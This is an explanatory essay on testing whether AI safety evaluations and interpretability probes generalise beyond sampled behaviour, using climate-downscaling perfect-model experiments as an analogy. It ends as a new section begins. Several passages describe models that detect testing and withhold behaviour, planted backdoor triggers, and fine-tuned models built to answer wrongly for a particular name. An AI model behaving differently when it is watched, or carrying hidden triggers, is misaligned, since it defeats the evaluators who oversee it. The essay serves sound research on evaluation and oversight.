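# Testing how well evaluation and interpretability methods generalise to behaviour they never sampled

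## How a method can be scored on behaviour it never saw

Developers, outside auditors and government institutes run safety evaluations on an AI system to judge how it will behave once people use it. They give the system some tasks or prompts, record what it does, and draw a conclusion about the rest of its behaviour. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a system's behaviour from the computations inside it, similarly work out an explanation on some inputs and then rely on it for others. Both groups apply conclusions from a finite set of tests to an open-ended range of uses, and once the system is released, nobody has a set of correct answers to check those conclusions against.

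The safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all depend on this step. According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), testers usually list the ways a system could cause harm, then design proxy tasks to stand in for the harmful activity. The paper recommends that developers declare and justify the assumptions behind such tests. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI site, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance.

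One way to test whether a method generalises to behaviour it never sampled is to use a *testbed*, a constructed setting whose builders know the true answer and can grade the method against it. This answer, the *ground truth*, is what the system really does or computes, which the builders know because they put it there or measured every case. Climate science has an older name for this design, the *perfect-model experiment*, in which a simulation's output stands in for reality and researchers give a forecasting method only part of it. The simulation need not be accurate, as long as it supplies the answers for the part withheld from the method.

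### Why behaviour goes unsampled

A method learns from *sampled behaviour* and has to predict *unsampled behaviour* without having seen it. Behaviour can go unsampled for three reasons, which call for different remedies.

A test may miss a behaviour because the behaviour is rare. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 responses, a test of 1,000 prompts will miss it about 99 times in 100, even if testers draw the prompts at random from the same traffic the chatbot will later receive. A larger test is more likely to catch it but takes more resources to run.

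Unseen behaviour may arise on inputs that differ from those tested. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. An owner in a snowy region meets snow on nearly every trip. Another million dry miles of testing would not reveal how the car drives in snow, so it has to be tested in snow.

The system may also withhold the behaviour during tests. A *responsive system* behaves differently depending on whether it judges that it is being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell, or its stated belief, that it is being tested. Some current models can tell whether they are being tested and change their behaviour in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for that report.

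Srivastava's mathematics treats behaviour that a model withholds during tests as a case of different inputs, since the model must be reacting to some feature that is rare in tests and common in deployment. This is formally right, but withheld behaviour is much harder to test for in practice. Testers can drive out and record snow, which exists independently of them, but any input they build may contain the signs of a test that the model reacts to.

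### The design and its notation

A test of extrapolation in a testbed runs as follows.

1. Choose a system whose true behaviour is available.
2. Mark off a sampled region and let the method see examples from there only.
3. Fit the method to those examples.
4. Score its predictions on fresh cases from the sampled region, and separately on cases from the unsampled region.
5. Repeat with other systems, taking each in turn as the truth. This set of systems is the *ensemble*.

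A "region" can be a kind of input (such as dry roads), a range of frequencies (everything common enough to turn up in a test), or a kind of occasion (those the system classifies as tests), so the same five steps apply to all three reasons.

R_S is the method's average error on fresh cases from the sampled region, and R_U is its average error on the unsampled region. The *degradation ratio* is R_U/R_S, and a ratio of 1 means that the method performs as well outside the region it learned from as inside it. Each system in the ensemble has its own ratio, and the mean and worst ratios are both useful summaries.

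R_S has to be measured on fresh cases because a method can score perfectly on its own training examples by memorising them, which would make R_S zero and the ratio meaningless. Even with fresh cases, the ratio can mislead by itself, so both errors should be reported with it. An error that grows from 0.1% to 1% gives a ratio of 10 but may do no harm. An error that grows from 30% to 45% gives a ratio of only 1.5, even though the method was inaccurate to begin with.

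The mean describes how the method performs on a typical member of the ensemble, so it depends on which systems the ensemble contains. The worst value matters more for safety, but it is only the worst among the systems that people thought to include.

In *The Neural Testbed* (2021), Osband, Wen and colleagues at DeepMind built a loop very similar to this one. Their program generates a random classification problem from a small neural network, trains a learning method on data from it, compares the method's predicted probabilities with the exact ones, and starts again with a new problem. Because the generator can always produce fresh test data, nobody can tune a method to a fixed set of questions. The seven methods they compared had almost the same ordinary accuracy, from 79.0% to 79.6%. But average loss ranged from 0.95 for the best method to 1.38 for the worst when they had to predict ten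 labels jointly, which requires capturing how the labels depend on one another.

Osband and colleagues drew their test points from the same distribution as the training points, so this testbed measures R_S and has no R_U. They write that success in such a simple setting is no great achievement, but failure there may expose a fundamental flaw in a method. This is true of testbeds in general, at least when the simple setting is an easier version of the hard one.

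### Three models with the same score

Suppose somebody builds three synthetic models, A, B and C, which accept some requests and refuse others. An evaluator who has seen only English requests fits a method that predicts whether a model will accept or refuse any given request. The unsampled region is requests in other languages, where A follows the same rule as in English, B occasionally departs from it, and C often does.

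| Invented model | R_S | R_U | R_U/R_S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| B | 2% | 15% | 7.5 |
| C | 2% | 40% | 20 |

The mean ratio is 9.5 and the worst is 20. An evaluator with only the first column could not tell the three models apart. A larger English sample would not help, because it would only make the 2% figure more precise, and A and C differ only in the other languages.

Suppose the evaluator applies the method to a real system and again finds an error of 2% in English. The ensemble shows that this is compatible with an error of 40% elsewhere. It supports a more specific conclusion only if the real system resembles the members of the ensemble in whatever makes their behaviour change, or stay the same, outside the sampled region. For example, multiplying by the mean ratio gives a forecast of 19% elsewhere, but this would be justified only if the real system were something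 like a random draw from A, B and C, and the builder picked those three. Adding nine more copies of A to the ensemble would lower the mean ratio to about 3.1 without any change in the method or the real system.

Real models can differ as much as the invented ones. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned a hundred copies of the language model BERT on one dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all hundred scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs in which the subject and object trade places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On these pairs, the worst copy scored 0% and the best scored 66.2%. These are the models' own errors, whereas the invented table shows the errors of a method that predicts models,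 but in both, the scores vary little on one kind of case and widely on another.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They found underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction, in some cases by changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes a training run's starting point.

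Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which a model learns the wrong thing because of flaws in its training data. One skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any classifier trained well on such data would learn to use the ink, so retraining reproduces the defect. With underspecification, the defect changes from one training run to the next, so an ensemble with only one run of each kind of system will miss some of the variation that matters.

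D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which probe a model on subgroups, on shifted data or on deliberately altered inputs. This is good advice, but a stress test only enlarges the sampled region, and a model that scores well on one test set may not score well on the next. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares how training runs rank on two test sets. It ranks them by the share of images for which small changes provably cannot change the model's answer. The two rankings agreed closely for handwritten digits. For a dataset called Mars Frost, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%, so picking the top run on the first set was a poor way to find one that would do well on the second.

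Agreement between models is also weaker evidence about rare cases. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) trained language models that differed only in their random seed. The models' predictions converged faster and more reliably on frequent words than on infrequent ones.

### Why a sample needs an assumption

We can use a system's score on a random sample of cases to predict its score on cases outside the test, but only if those cases come from the same source. The prediction needs no theory of how the system works. For example, if a system answers 60% of a random sample of cybersecurity questions correctly, we can expect it to get about 60% right on further questions from the same set. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives this example and adds that real tasks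 do not come from a standardised set.

Without that, a finite record of inputs and outputs does not limit how a system behaves on other inputs. A look-up table containing only the correct answers to the test questions would get full marks but have no ability beyond the test. Another program could recognise the test questions, answer them harmlessly, and be dangerous on everything else. Such programs exist for any finite test. Most people would dismiss them as descriptions of a real language model, and probably rightly, but they would be relying on a belief about how training shapes models that did not come from the test results.

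In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) considers an evaluator who sees a model's outputs on test questions that may have been in its training data, and who assumes nothing about the model or how its developers trained it. Talwar proves that this evaluator can be accurate if and only if nearly all the probability in the distribution of interest falls on a small number of inputs. Word use can meet this condition. In a Reddit dataset with 3.46 million distinct words, 1,000 words make up nearly three quarters of all occurrences and 100,000 make up nearly 99%. A tester of a text-to-speech program could therefore test much of what matters by checking common words one after another, even if those words were in its training data. But this works because the test covers almost everything, so it involves no extrapolation.

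Talwar also shows that some extra structure in the correct function can substitute for coverage. If the function is linear, its value at x must equal its value at x + r minus its value at r, for any r. An evaluator can therefore work out the correct answer at x from the model's answers at other points, provided that the model is right at most of them. Such procedures, called self-correctors, come from program testing and let an evaluator check a model on new inputs without an answer key. They require an assumption about the function, here linearity, and it is hard to think of an equivalent for "gives safe advice".

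Srivastava puts a number on the loss when no such assumption is available. Take two models that behave identically except on certain trigger inputs, where one is harmful. Let ε be the share of triggers in the test distribution, δ their share in deployment, m the number of test cases, and L the difference in harm on trigger inputs. With probability (1 − ε)^m the test contains no trigger, and the evaluator sees the same thing from both models. Any estimate will then be wrong for at least one of them. The result is a lower bound on the expected error, in the worst case, of

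(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

If triggers appear in one out of 10,000 test cases and in half of all deployment cases, the bound on the error for a test of 1,000 cases with L = 1 is about 0.11. That is a large error, since the true risk is either 0 or 0.5. The argument applies to worst cases and is not an estimate of how often real models have such triggers.

### Three conditions for an inference

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three conditions for inferring behaviour in deployment from test results. (Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour.) The conditions are close to the textbook requirements for any inference from a sample to a population.

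*Statistical sufficiency* means that the test is large enough to separate a real difference from noise. Rare behaviour makes this condition hard to meet. If a model produces no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, its harm rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were one in a thousand, a test of that size would still find no harmful outputs 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

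*Distributional validity* means that the test inputs represent the inputs of deployment. Kaur argues that it matters because all the harm could come from inputs that are very rare in the test but make up almost all of deployment. A test that finds no harm therefore places no upper limit on harm in deployment, unless some assumption links the two distributions. Kaur also found that prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, though, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, as their designers intended.

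*Structural generalisation* means that passing a test reflects a lasting property of the model, so the model would still pass if the particular test items changed. A model that refuses a harmful request in the present tense but grants it in the past tense fails this condition, because it has learned to refuse a particular wording. The condition covers behaviour that a model withholds during a test, but it is broader, because a model can also fail it without suspecting that it is being tested.

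Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint. Kaur describes its mathematics as elementary, and its figures for current benchmarks are based on assumed harm rates. The argument about linking assumptions doesn't depend on any of this. However, the conditions don't include a way to check whether the last one holds, and a testbed can help with that.

Kaur comes close to proposing a small ensemble of models with known ground truth. To interpret a failure to find harm, evaluators need a *positive control*, a reference model that certainly has the capability in question, on which they can measure how often their procedure brings it out. They also need to know how often the procedure flags an acceptable model. If a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine. If it succeeds against 90%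 of both, an unsuccessful campaign doesn't change the odds. If the real target holds back under test and the reference model does not, the measured rate will overstate how well the procedure works on the target.

### Testbed evals, model organisms and probes

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) developed the idea of grading safety tools this way in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They worried that humans would be unable to check the work of very capable systems, so developers would have to train on examples people can judge and hope the training carries over to the rest. Nobody can directly observe whether it does, so they proposed studying analogous cases where the answers are available, much as aerospace engineers test parts in a wind tunnel before a flight.

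The study used 69 pairs of datasets, each with a source and a target. A *reward model*, which judges which of two responses better follows an instruction, was trained on the source and tested on the target. One model trained on Python programming instructions scored 84% on questions about US history. But more carefully chosen targets showed that the models tended to prefer whichever response read more like ordinary internet text, which had happened to be the right answer in the earlier tests. On the 15 hardest pairs, techniques that use a model's internal representations beat standard fine-tuning, but on 6 of the 15 they did about as well as guessing or worse.

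A high degradation ratio, R_U, need not be a failure of generalisation, because the unsampled cases may simply be harder. In GENIES, Clymer and colleagues account for this by dividing a model's accuracy on the target by the accuracy it can reach after training on target data. This distinguishes a failure to generalise from an inability to do the target task.

By 2024 this work had grown into a proposal for "testbed evals", which assess how well developers' tools work rather than how safe a particular system is. Before allowing a laboratory to deploy a model, a regulator could require it to show that its interpretability tools find planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Under the proposal, a testbed should vary in every respect that is irrelevant to its analogy with the real problem, so that success does not depend on one accident of its construction.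 It should also be hard to game. In TrojAI, a benchmark of planted backdoors, most triggers were simple patterns, so methods could score well by searching for simple patterns, which would be little use against a subtle trigger.

Researchers now often establish ground truth for language models by planting a behaviour. They deliberately train a model to have a known behaviour, then test whether a method can find it without access to information about that training. Such a model is called a *model organism*, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. A planted behaviour may not resemble one that arises by accident, just as an invented example may not resemble a real one.

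The methods fall into two groups. *Black-box* methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, for example by asking questions or comparing answers to slightly different prompts. *White-box* methods also use the model's weights, the numbers set during training, or its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The simplest white-box tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property. To build a probe for truth, they feed the model statements labelled true or false, record the activations, and fit a classifier that separates the true statements from the false ones.

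White-box methods might reveal an internal sign of a behaviour before the behaviour has appeared in any test. But a probe also learns from a sample, and it can learn to detect something that merely accompanies truth in that sample, such as the topic or phrasing. Srivastava's analysis gives a white-box evaluator a guarantee that a black-box evaluator lacks. The number of samples needed to estimate deployment risk grows with 1/(γ²t²), where γ measures the probe's quality and t is the error the evaluator will tolerate. However, Srivastava allows this evaluator to use samples from deployment, and correcting for the probe's mistakes requires its error rate there (an R_U), not its error rate on familiar statements (an R_S).

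## Climate science: predicting a simulated future from a simulated past

Global climate models simulate the atmosphere and oceans by dividing them into a grid and calculating how each cell changes over time. In simulations of a century or more, a cell is typically 100 to 200 km wide, so a single temperature may cover a city, nearby farmland and open sea. City planners preparing for heatwaves may need figures for areas 1 to 10 km wide. *Statistical downscaling* provides this local detail by learning from past decades how a model's coarse output relates to local measurements, then applying the same relation to the model's output for the future.

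Suppose a model's July afternoons have been 2°C cooler than those measured in the city. The simplest kind of downscaling adds 2°C to every July afternoon temperature the model projects for 2090. Most methods are more elaborate, but all rely on the *stationarity assumption*, that a relation found in the past will still hold after the climate has changed. The past decades are the sampled region, and the warmer future is the unsampled one.

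Researchers usually cross-validate a downscaling method by training it on part of the historical record and scoring it on the rest. This measures R_S, the error on fresh cases from the sampled region. But Lanzante, Dixon and colleagues (2018), in *Some Pitfalls in Statistical Downscaling of Future Climate*, point out that two periods of the recent past differ from each other much less than either differs from the distant future, and in different ways. A strict test of the assumption that the method will still work then would need observations from the future.

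### A simulated future in place of the real one

The Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), a US government climate laboratory in Princeton, gets round this by using simulation output in place of observations, as described in GFDL's *The Stationarity Assumption in Statistical Downscaling*. The researchers start with an unusually detailed simulation, with cells about 25 km wide, that covers both recent decades and the end of this century. They treat its output as the truth, then average it over cells about 200 km wide, each covering 64 of the small ones. The averaged copy stands in for the output of an ordinary climate model, and the downscaling method has to recover the detail that the averaging removed.

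In a test published in 2016, the team used daily maximum temperatures across the contiguous United States. They trained the method on both versions for 1979–2008, then gave it only the blurred version for 2086–2095. They compared its results, day by day and cell by cell, with the detailed version they had held back.

The method was a variant of a common type that matches temperatures by rank. For each place and calendar month, it sorts the blurred and detailed temperatures separately, pairs them from coolest to hottest, and fits a line of several straight segments through the pairs. If the hottest tenth of days begins at 30°C in the blurred version and at 33°C in the detailed one, a blurred reading of 30°C becomes 33°C.

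The team had two 30-year simulations of the historical period. To measure R_S, they trained the method on one and scored it on the other, then swapped them. To measure R_U, they trained it on all 60 years and scored it on two simulated futures with the same high emissions but different sea surface temperatures. Daily maximum temperatures over land were on average about 5.0 K warmer than in the historical period in the milder future and about 7.2 K warmer in the hotter one.

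The method's mean absolute error (the average size of its errors, ignoring their sign) was 18.5% higher in the milder future than in the historical period and 38.6% higher in the hotter future, giving degradation ratios of about 1.19 and 1.39. The error also grew faster than the temperature. If it had grown in proportion to the warming, the 18.5% increase in the milder future would have implied an increase of only about 27% in the hotter one.

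Harder test cases do not explain these ratios. Before downscaling, the blurred and detailed versions differed by an average of 1.51 K in the historical period, 1.50 K in the milder future and 1.47 K in the hotter one, so the method had about the same amount of detail to recover each time. Lanzante and colleagues report that the method remained useful in the future, removing 30–40% of the initial error, compared with about half in the historical period.

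### Where the errors grew

The increase in error varied widely around the national average. Over much of the central United States, the error barely increased. In the hotter future, the ratio was below 1.15 in Iowa but above 5 in the coastal parts of Broward and Miami-Dade counties in Florida. At one grid point near Miami, the average error reached 7.3 K. Neither the amount of warming nor the difficulty of the original task is a good guide to where the method fails. Iowa warmed by about 3 K more than southeastern Florida did. The original task was hardest in the mountains of the West, where the blurred and detailed versions differed most, but the largest ratios were near the coasts.

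The main reason appears to be that the method was given temperatures above the range it had learned from. A 200 km cell near a coast includes some ocean, which heats and cools slowly, so the cell's temperature varies little from one July day to the next. Suppose the hottest July day in the blurred historical record is 3 K above the July average at a coastal site and 10 K above it at an inland site. After 5 K of warming, an average July day on the coast is hotter than anything in the training data, while an average July day inland is well within the range. Sea breezes and other coastal weather may also change as the climate warms, in ways that a method can't easily learn from the past.

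The timing of the errors fits this explanation, since they grew most in summer and very little in winter. The method learns a separate relation for each calendar month, using extra days from the two weeks on either side. For April, these include some warmer days from early May, which extend the temperature range upwards. The weeks around the hottest month are mostly cooler, so they add few high temperatures. Within the spring and autumn months, the ratio was higher at the warm end, such as in late April and early November, so its graph over the year has a sawtooth shape. The weather does not change abruptly on the first of the month, so this pattern suggests that the errors come from how the method was trained.

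Users can look out for this kind of failure without a testbed by checking whether a future temperature exceeds those in the training data, although this doesn't show how large the resulting error is. The team later found another kind of failure, which this check would miss.

### Two versions that look alike in the past

Lanzante and colleagues compared two versions of quantile mapping, a widely used method that also matches temperatures by rank. One version adjusts the temperatures directly. The other subtracts the average for the time of year from each temperature, adjusts what remains (the anomaly), and adds the average back. For future days, it uses the future average for that time of year. The table gives the skill scores they report for two places, where higher is better.

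| Place and month | Period | Using temperatures | Using anomalies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sixmile Bend, Florida (July) | Historical | 42.8 | 39.9 |
| Sixmile Bend, Florida (July) | Future | 5.1 | 42.1 |
| Carbondale, Colorado (May) | Historical | 29.0 | 21.8 |
| Carbondale, Colorado (May) | Future | 71.2 | 24.7 |

In both places, the version that uses temperatures scores a few points higher on the historical period. Choosing it for that reason would have been right in Colorado but would have lost nearly all the skill in Florida.

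At Sixmile Bend, most future July days are hotter than the hottest July day in the blurred training data. Quantile mapping has no rule for such days, so it applies the correction it learned for the hottest training day. That correction is the largest, because the gap between the blurred and detailed versions at this site widens as the temperature rises. The method therefore added too much to most days of the month, and its output was too hot at a site where the blurred data had been too cool.

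The fallback dates from a time when researchers mainly used these methods to refine data about the past, and few days would have fallen outside the range. The version using anomalies still worked because subtracting each period's own average brings the future days roughly back into the historical range.

Snow caused the problem at Carbondale, which is high in the mountains. On historical May days with snow on the ground, the detailed cell was often about 10 K colder than the blurred one, which takes in lower land without snow. On days without snow, the two nearly agreed. The method fitted a single relation to all these days, and this relation resembled the snowy one at low temperatures and the snow-free one at high temperatures. By the end of the century, the simulation had no snow there in May. The version using temperatures correctly treated most of the warmer days as snow-free. The version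 using anomalies removed the warming before applying the correction, so it cooled many days as though there were still snow.

A check for unusually high inputs would not catch this, because removing the warming had made the future days look like ordinary historical ones. The presence of snow had changed, and the method had no information about snow. Separating the snowy days from the others in the historical record would have revealed two different relations, but Lanzante and colleagues think it would have been difficult, if not impossible, to discover from historical data alone that each version fails where the other succeeds. The simulated future gave them a reason to look at snow. They suggest that a method could use one relation for snowy days and another for the rest.

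The same thing could happen wherever two processes contribute to the weather and their shares change. Snow near the Great Lakes comes partly from large storms and partly from cold air passing over open water. Lanzante and colleagues imagine a climate model that simulates the storms well and the lake snow badly. A downscaling method trained on the past could learn an acceptable compromise between the two kinds of snow, then do much worse as storms contribute less and longer ice-free seasons produce more lake snow.

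GFDL's simulation is poorly suited to testing this idea because it does not reproduce a realistic seasonal cycle of ice on large lakes. The team found large spring temperature errors around the Great Lakes, but considered them suspect for this reason and did not investigate them. A testbed can produce failures that would not occur elsewhere, so it matters whether the cause of a failure also exists outside the testbed.

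The faults in Florida and Colorado could affect a lot of published data, because methods with a component of this type produced most of the downscaled US climate data on public servers. Lanzante and colleagues say that the only way to know how far each method is affected is to run it through the testbed. They also cite a separate perfect-model study of California's Sierra Nevada, in which two popular methods gave less accurate temperatures for the late 21st century than the coarse output they were supposed to improve. Elsewhere, Lanzante and colleagues found that downscaling usually helps.

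In the original design, the blurred input is an exact average of the truth, so its only fault is a lack of detail. An ordinary climate model also has errors, which may change as the climate warms. Leaving these errors out made it easier to trace each failure to a cause, but it also makes success in this testbed weaker evidence than success in a more realistic one. Lanzante and colleagues propose using two different simulations, one as the truth and the other as the input.

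Dixon and Lanzante (2018), in *Evaluating the performance of statistical downscaling and bias correction methods*, report results from two variants of the design. They conclude that the usual evaluations on historical data are unlikely to predict when and where a method will make large errors in the future. They also give examples of changes to the methods that reduce some of these errors.

### Testing on several simulators

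All the results so far use one simulator as the truth. A method might do well because it has captured something general about climate, or because it happens to suit that simulator. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026), a set of standard tests for climate models, addresses this by using several simulators.

Their perfect-model experiments test machine-learning climate models, which learn from data instead of being built from physical equations. A developer trains a model on a simulator's historical output. The model then predicts that simulator's future daily temperature and precipitation under a moderate-emissions scenario it has not seen. This is harder than the task in GFDL's testbed, where the method received a blurred version of the future and only had to fill in the detail.

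The three simulators differ in *climate sensitivity*, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. It is about 5.2 K in CESM2, 3.6 K in MPI-ESM and 2.3 K in GISS ModelE2. A model that predicted 2 K of warming whatever its training data would score well on a simulator that warmed by 2 K but be wrong on the others. To do well on all three, a model has to infer from each simulated past how strongly that climate will respond. High sensitivity also makes a simulator's future differ more from its past, so a model that mostly repeats its training data is less likely to score well by luck.

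CESM2's sensitivity is above the 2.0 to 5.0 K range that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considers very likely for the real Earth. CESM2 can still serve as a testbed, because a testbed only needs a known answer.

However, ClimateBench v2.0 requires developers to submit results only for CESM2. The other two simulators are optional, though Watson-Parris and colleagues encourage their use. The argument about luck doesn't apply to a developer who tests against CESM2 alone, although CESM2 is probably the hardest of the three to match by chance.

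A poor score may also mean that the past did not contain enough information. Greenhouse gases warm the climate, while aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, mostly cool it. A sensitive climate with strong aerosol cooling can warm as much over the historical period as a less sensitive climate with weak cooling, even though their futures differ. Watson-Parris and colleagues tested how much this matters in a small perfect-model experiment. They took the global temperature record of another simulator, NorESM2-LM, as the truth and fitted a simple climate model to it. With the record up to 2014, the predictions for the middle of this century spanned almost a kelvin. Adding the years from 2015 to 2025 cut the variance of the predictions by about half and centred them on the right answer. This is an idealised result for a single global number, and regional predictions would be harder, but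 it illustrates how much an extra decade of the same record can add when that decade includes rapid change.

### How many independent tests an ensemble contains

The main objection to ensembles of simulators is that the simulators are not independent. Climate research groups read the same papers, check their simulators against the same observations and borrow each other's code. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence that this makes the simulators alike. Some simulators with different names are nearly copies of each other, and in one study the review discusses, two simulators gave measurably closer results if they shared even a single component, such as the ocean or the land surface.

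A run of successes is weaker evidence when the simulators are not independent. Suppose a method fails in one out of five physically plausible climates. It would pass tests on all twelve of a set of independent simulators only about 7% of the time. If the twelve came from three independent families, and simulators within each family behaved alike, it would pass all twelve about 51% of the time.

Abramowitz and colleagues argue, however, that simulators should agree about any process that observations constrain well. Sharing the same equations for fluid motion, for example, is not a defect. Agreement is a concern when observations leave a process uncertain, because it may only mean that several groups adopted the same guess. Two simulators can therefore be independent for one question and not for another, so an ensemble has no single number of independent members.

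Abramowitz and colleagues also show how dependence between simulators can bias a perfect-model experiment. Researchers sometimes want to select the best simulators from a large ensemble, or give them more weight. To test a method for doing this, they remove one simulator and treat it as the truth. They select the remaining simulators that best match its past, and check whether these predict its future better than the whole ensemble does. Then they repeat the test with each of the other simulators as the truth. If the ensemble still contains a near-copy of the removed simulator, the method will select it and score very well. The real Earth has no near-copy in the ensemble, so the score would overstate how well the method predicts the real climate.

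The obvious remedy is to remove duplicates before the test. For general purposes, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend taking one simulator from each institution, except that researchers should drop near-copies from different institutions and keep simulators from the same institution if they work in substantially different ways.

A similar problem could arise in ClimateBench v2.0, which lets developers train some models on the simulated futures of other simulators. Its rule against using test-period output covers only the three test simulators, so a model could learn from the simulated future of a closely related simulator and do well without extrapolating very far.

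Removing duplicates does not correct an error that all the simulators share. Such an error makes them resemble one another more than they resemble the Earth, so a method could pass every test and still fail in reality. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore call success in a perfect-model experiment necessary but not sufficient. Watson-Parris and colleagues also acknowledge that their perfect-model experiments test whether a model generalises across the physics of different simulators, not whether it matches the real climate. Elsewhere in ClimateBench v2.0, they compare models with real observations since 2015 and with evidence about three past climates, the oldest from 127,000 years ago.

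Shared assumptions tend to make the tests easier, so they weaken the evidence from failures much less than the evidence from successes. Abramowitz and colleagues describe a study that selected simulators by how well they matched the historical record from 1956 to 2013. Simulators selected by average temperature also did well in perfect-model tests running to 2100. Those selected by the trend in temperature matched the past well but lost their advantage in the future. Someone with only the historical scores could reasonably have relied on the trend, since it sounds like the better guide to future warming.

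A failure found in a testbed will also occur in the real world if its cause is present there. Real climate models have coastal cells that straddle land and sea, and widely used downscaling methods have fallback rules like the one that failed in Florida, so there is good reason to expect the same kind of error in real projections. The size of that error is much less certain, and the ratio of 1.39 is not a forecast of how much worse downscaling will be in 2090, because it comes from one method, one variable and one simulator, with inputs that were blurred but otherwise accurate.

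Climate scientists also have an advantage over people who evaluate systems that react to being tested, because the climate does not react to being measured. The historical record may be a poor guide to a warmer world, but measurement did not distort the past behaviour it records.

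## Probes and simplified explanations outside the data they were fitted on

The climate testbeds test methods that work from a simulation's output. Interpretability researchers can also read what a language model computes before it answers. A model that gives a wrong answer may still have worked out the right one, for example if it was trained on people's labels and learned to repeat their mistakes. If a probe could find the right answer in the model's activations, people could use it on questions they can't check. Researchers call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. Like the reward models in GENIES, the probe would have to learn from cases people can check and then work on the others.

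### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a testbed for this problem. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name is "Bob". They made 96 of these "quirky" models from eight base models and 12 sets of binary questions.

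Bob's mistakes follow rules. A model answering for Bob accepts a sum if the result equals the true answer with its first digit raised by one, so it accepts 34 + 25 = 69 and rejects 34 + 25 = 59. It places a city in the Northern Hemisphere if the city's longitude is above zero, which puts Sydney in the north and New York in the south. A probe can't recover the truth by flipping Bob's answers, because these rules don't simply reverse it. The researchers know the correct answer to every question, whatever the model outputs.

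They also ranked the questions by difficulty, using measures such as the size of the smaller number in a sum, and called the easiest quarter of each set easy and the hardest quarter hard. In the main test, they fitted probes to the activations from Alice's easy questions and scored them on Bob's hard ones, so the questions became harder at the same time as the model's answers became unreliable. This imitates a situation in which people can confirm that a model is truthful on easy questions but not on the rest.

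The score was the AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A score well below 0.5 means the probe detects a real pattern but ranks the cases in reverse.

The best method scored 0.79. It runs the model on each question twice, once with each possible answer attached, and fits a logistic regression to both sets of activations. Mallen and colleagues compared this score with two others. The floor, 0.53, came from a probe that had learned to predict Bob's answers from the last layer. The ceiling, 0.87, came from a probe fitted to correct answers on Alice's prompts and tested on her hard questions. The share of the gap that the method recovered is

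(0.79 − 0.53)/(0.87 − 0.53),

or 75% when calculated from unrounded scores. The figure was 89% when the probes learned from Alice's questions of every difficulty and faced Bob's questions of every difficulty.

Both percentages measure how much of the gap a probe recovers, not its accuracy. A probe that recovers 75% of the gap still ranks a false case above a true one in about 21% of pairs. Recovery also varied widely around the average, from 92% on the sentiment of product reviews to 40% on science exam questions. It was negative on two other datasets, but the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes there. The floor and ceiling were therefore almost equal, and dividing by the gap between them greatly magnified small differences.

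The probe fitted on Alice's easy questions missed a quarter of the gap, mostly because it did not transfer fully to Bob's prompts. A probe fitted to the correct answers on Bob's own prompts recovered 98% of the gap, so nearly all the information was present in the activations.

On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the training data can't determine which of the two a probe has learned to predict. When the name changed to Bob, probes on the middle layers mostly continued to follow the truth, while some on later layers followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore tested the probes on new questions like those in training and used the earliest layer whose score above chance was at least 95% of the best layer's. Applying this rule takes no data from Bob's prompts, but they adopted it partly because they had seen the middle layers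 do better in this testbed, so it needs a test on other models.

They also tried a less ambitious method, which only flags untrustworthy answers. It learns the usual pattern of probe scores across layers on Alice's easy questions and measures how far a new case differs from it. The best version separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. It did worse on the sets where the models had hardly learned to behave differently for Bob, which suggests that it was not just detecting his name.

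The largest of these models had 12 billion parameters, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. Mallen and colleagues also point out a harder case that their design leaves out. A model might always produce its answers by a process that doesn't use the truth but agrees with it on every question people can check. Such a model would have no "Alice" prompts for a probe to learn from.

### Simplified versions of a network

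Other interpretability methods replace part of a network with a simpler version that people can understand, then use it to explain the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the two still agree on unfamiliar inputs.

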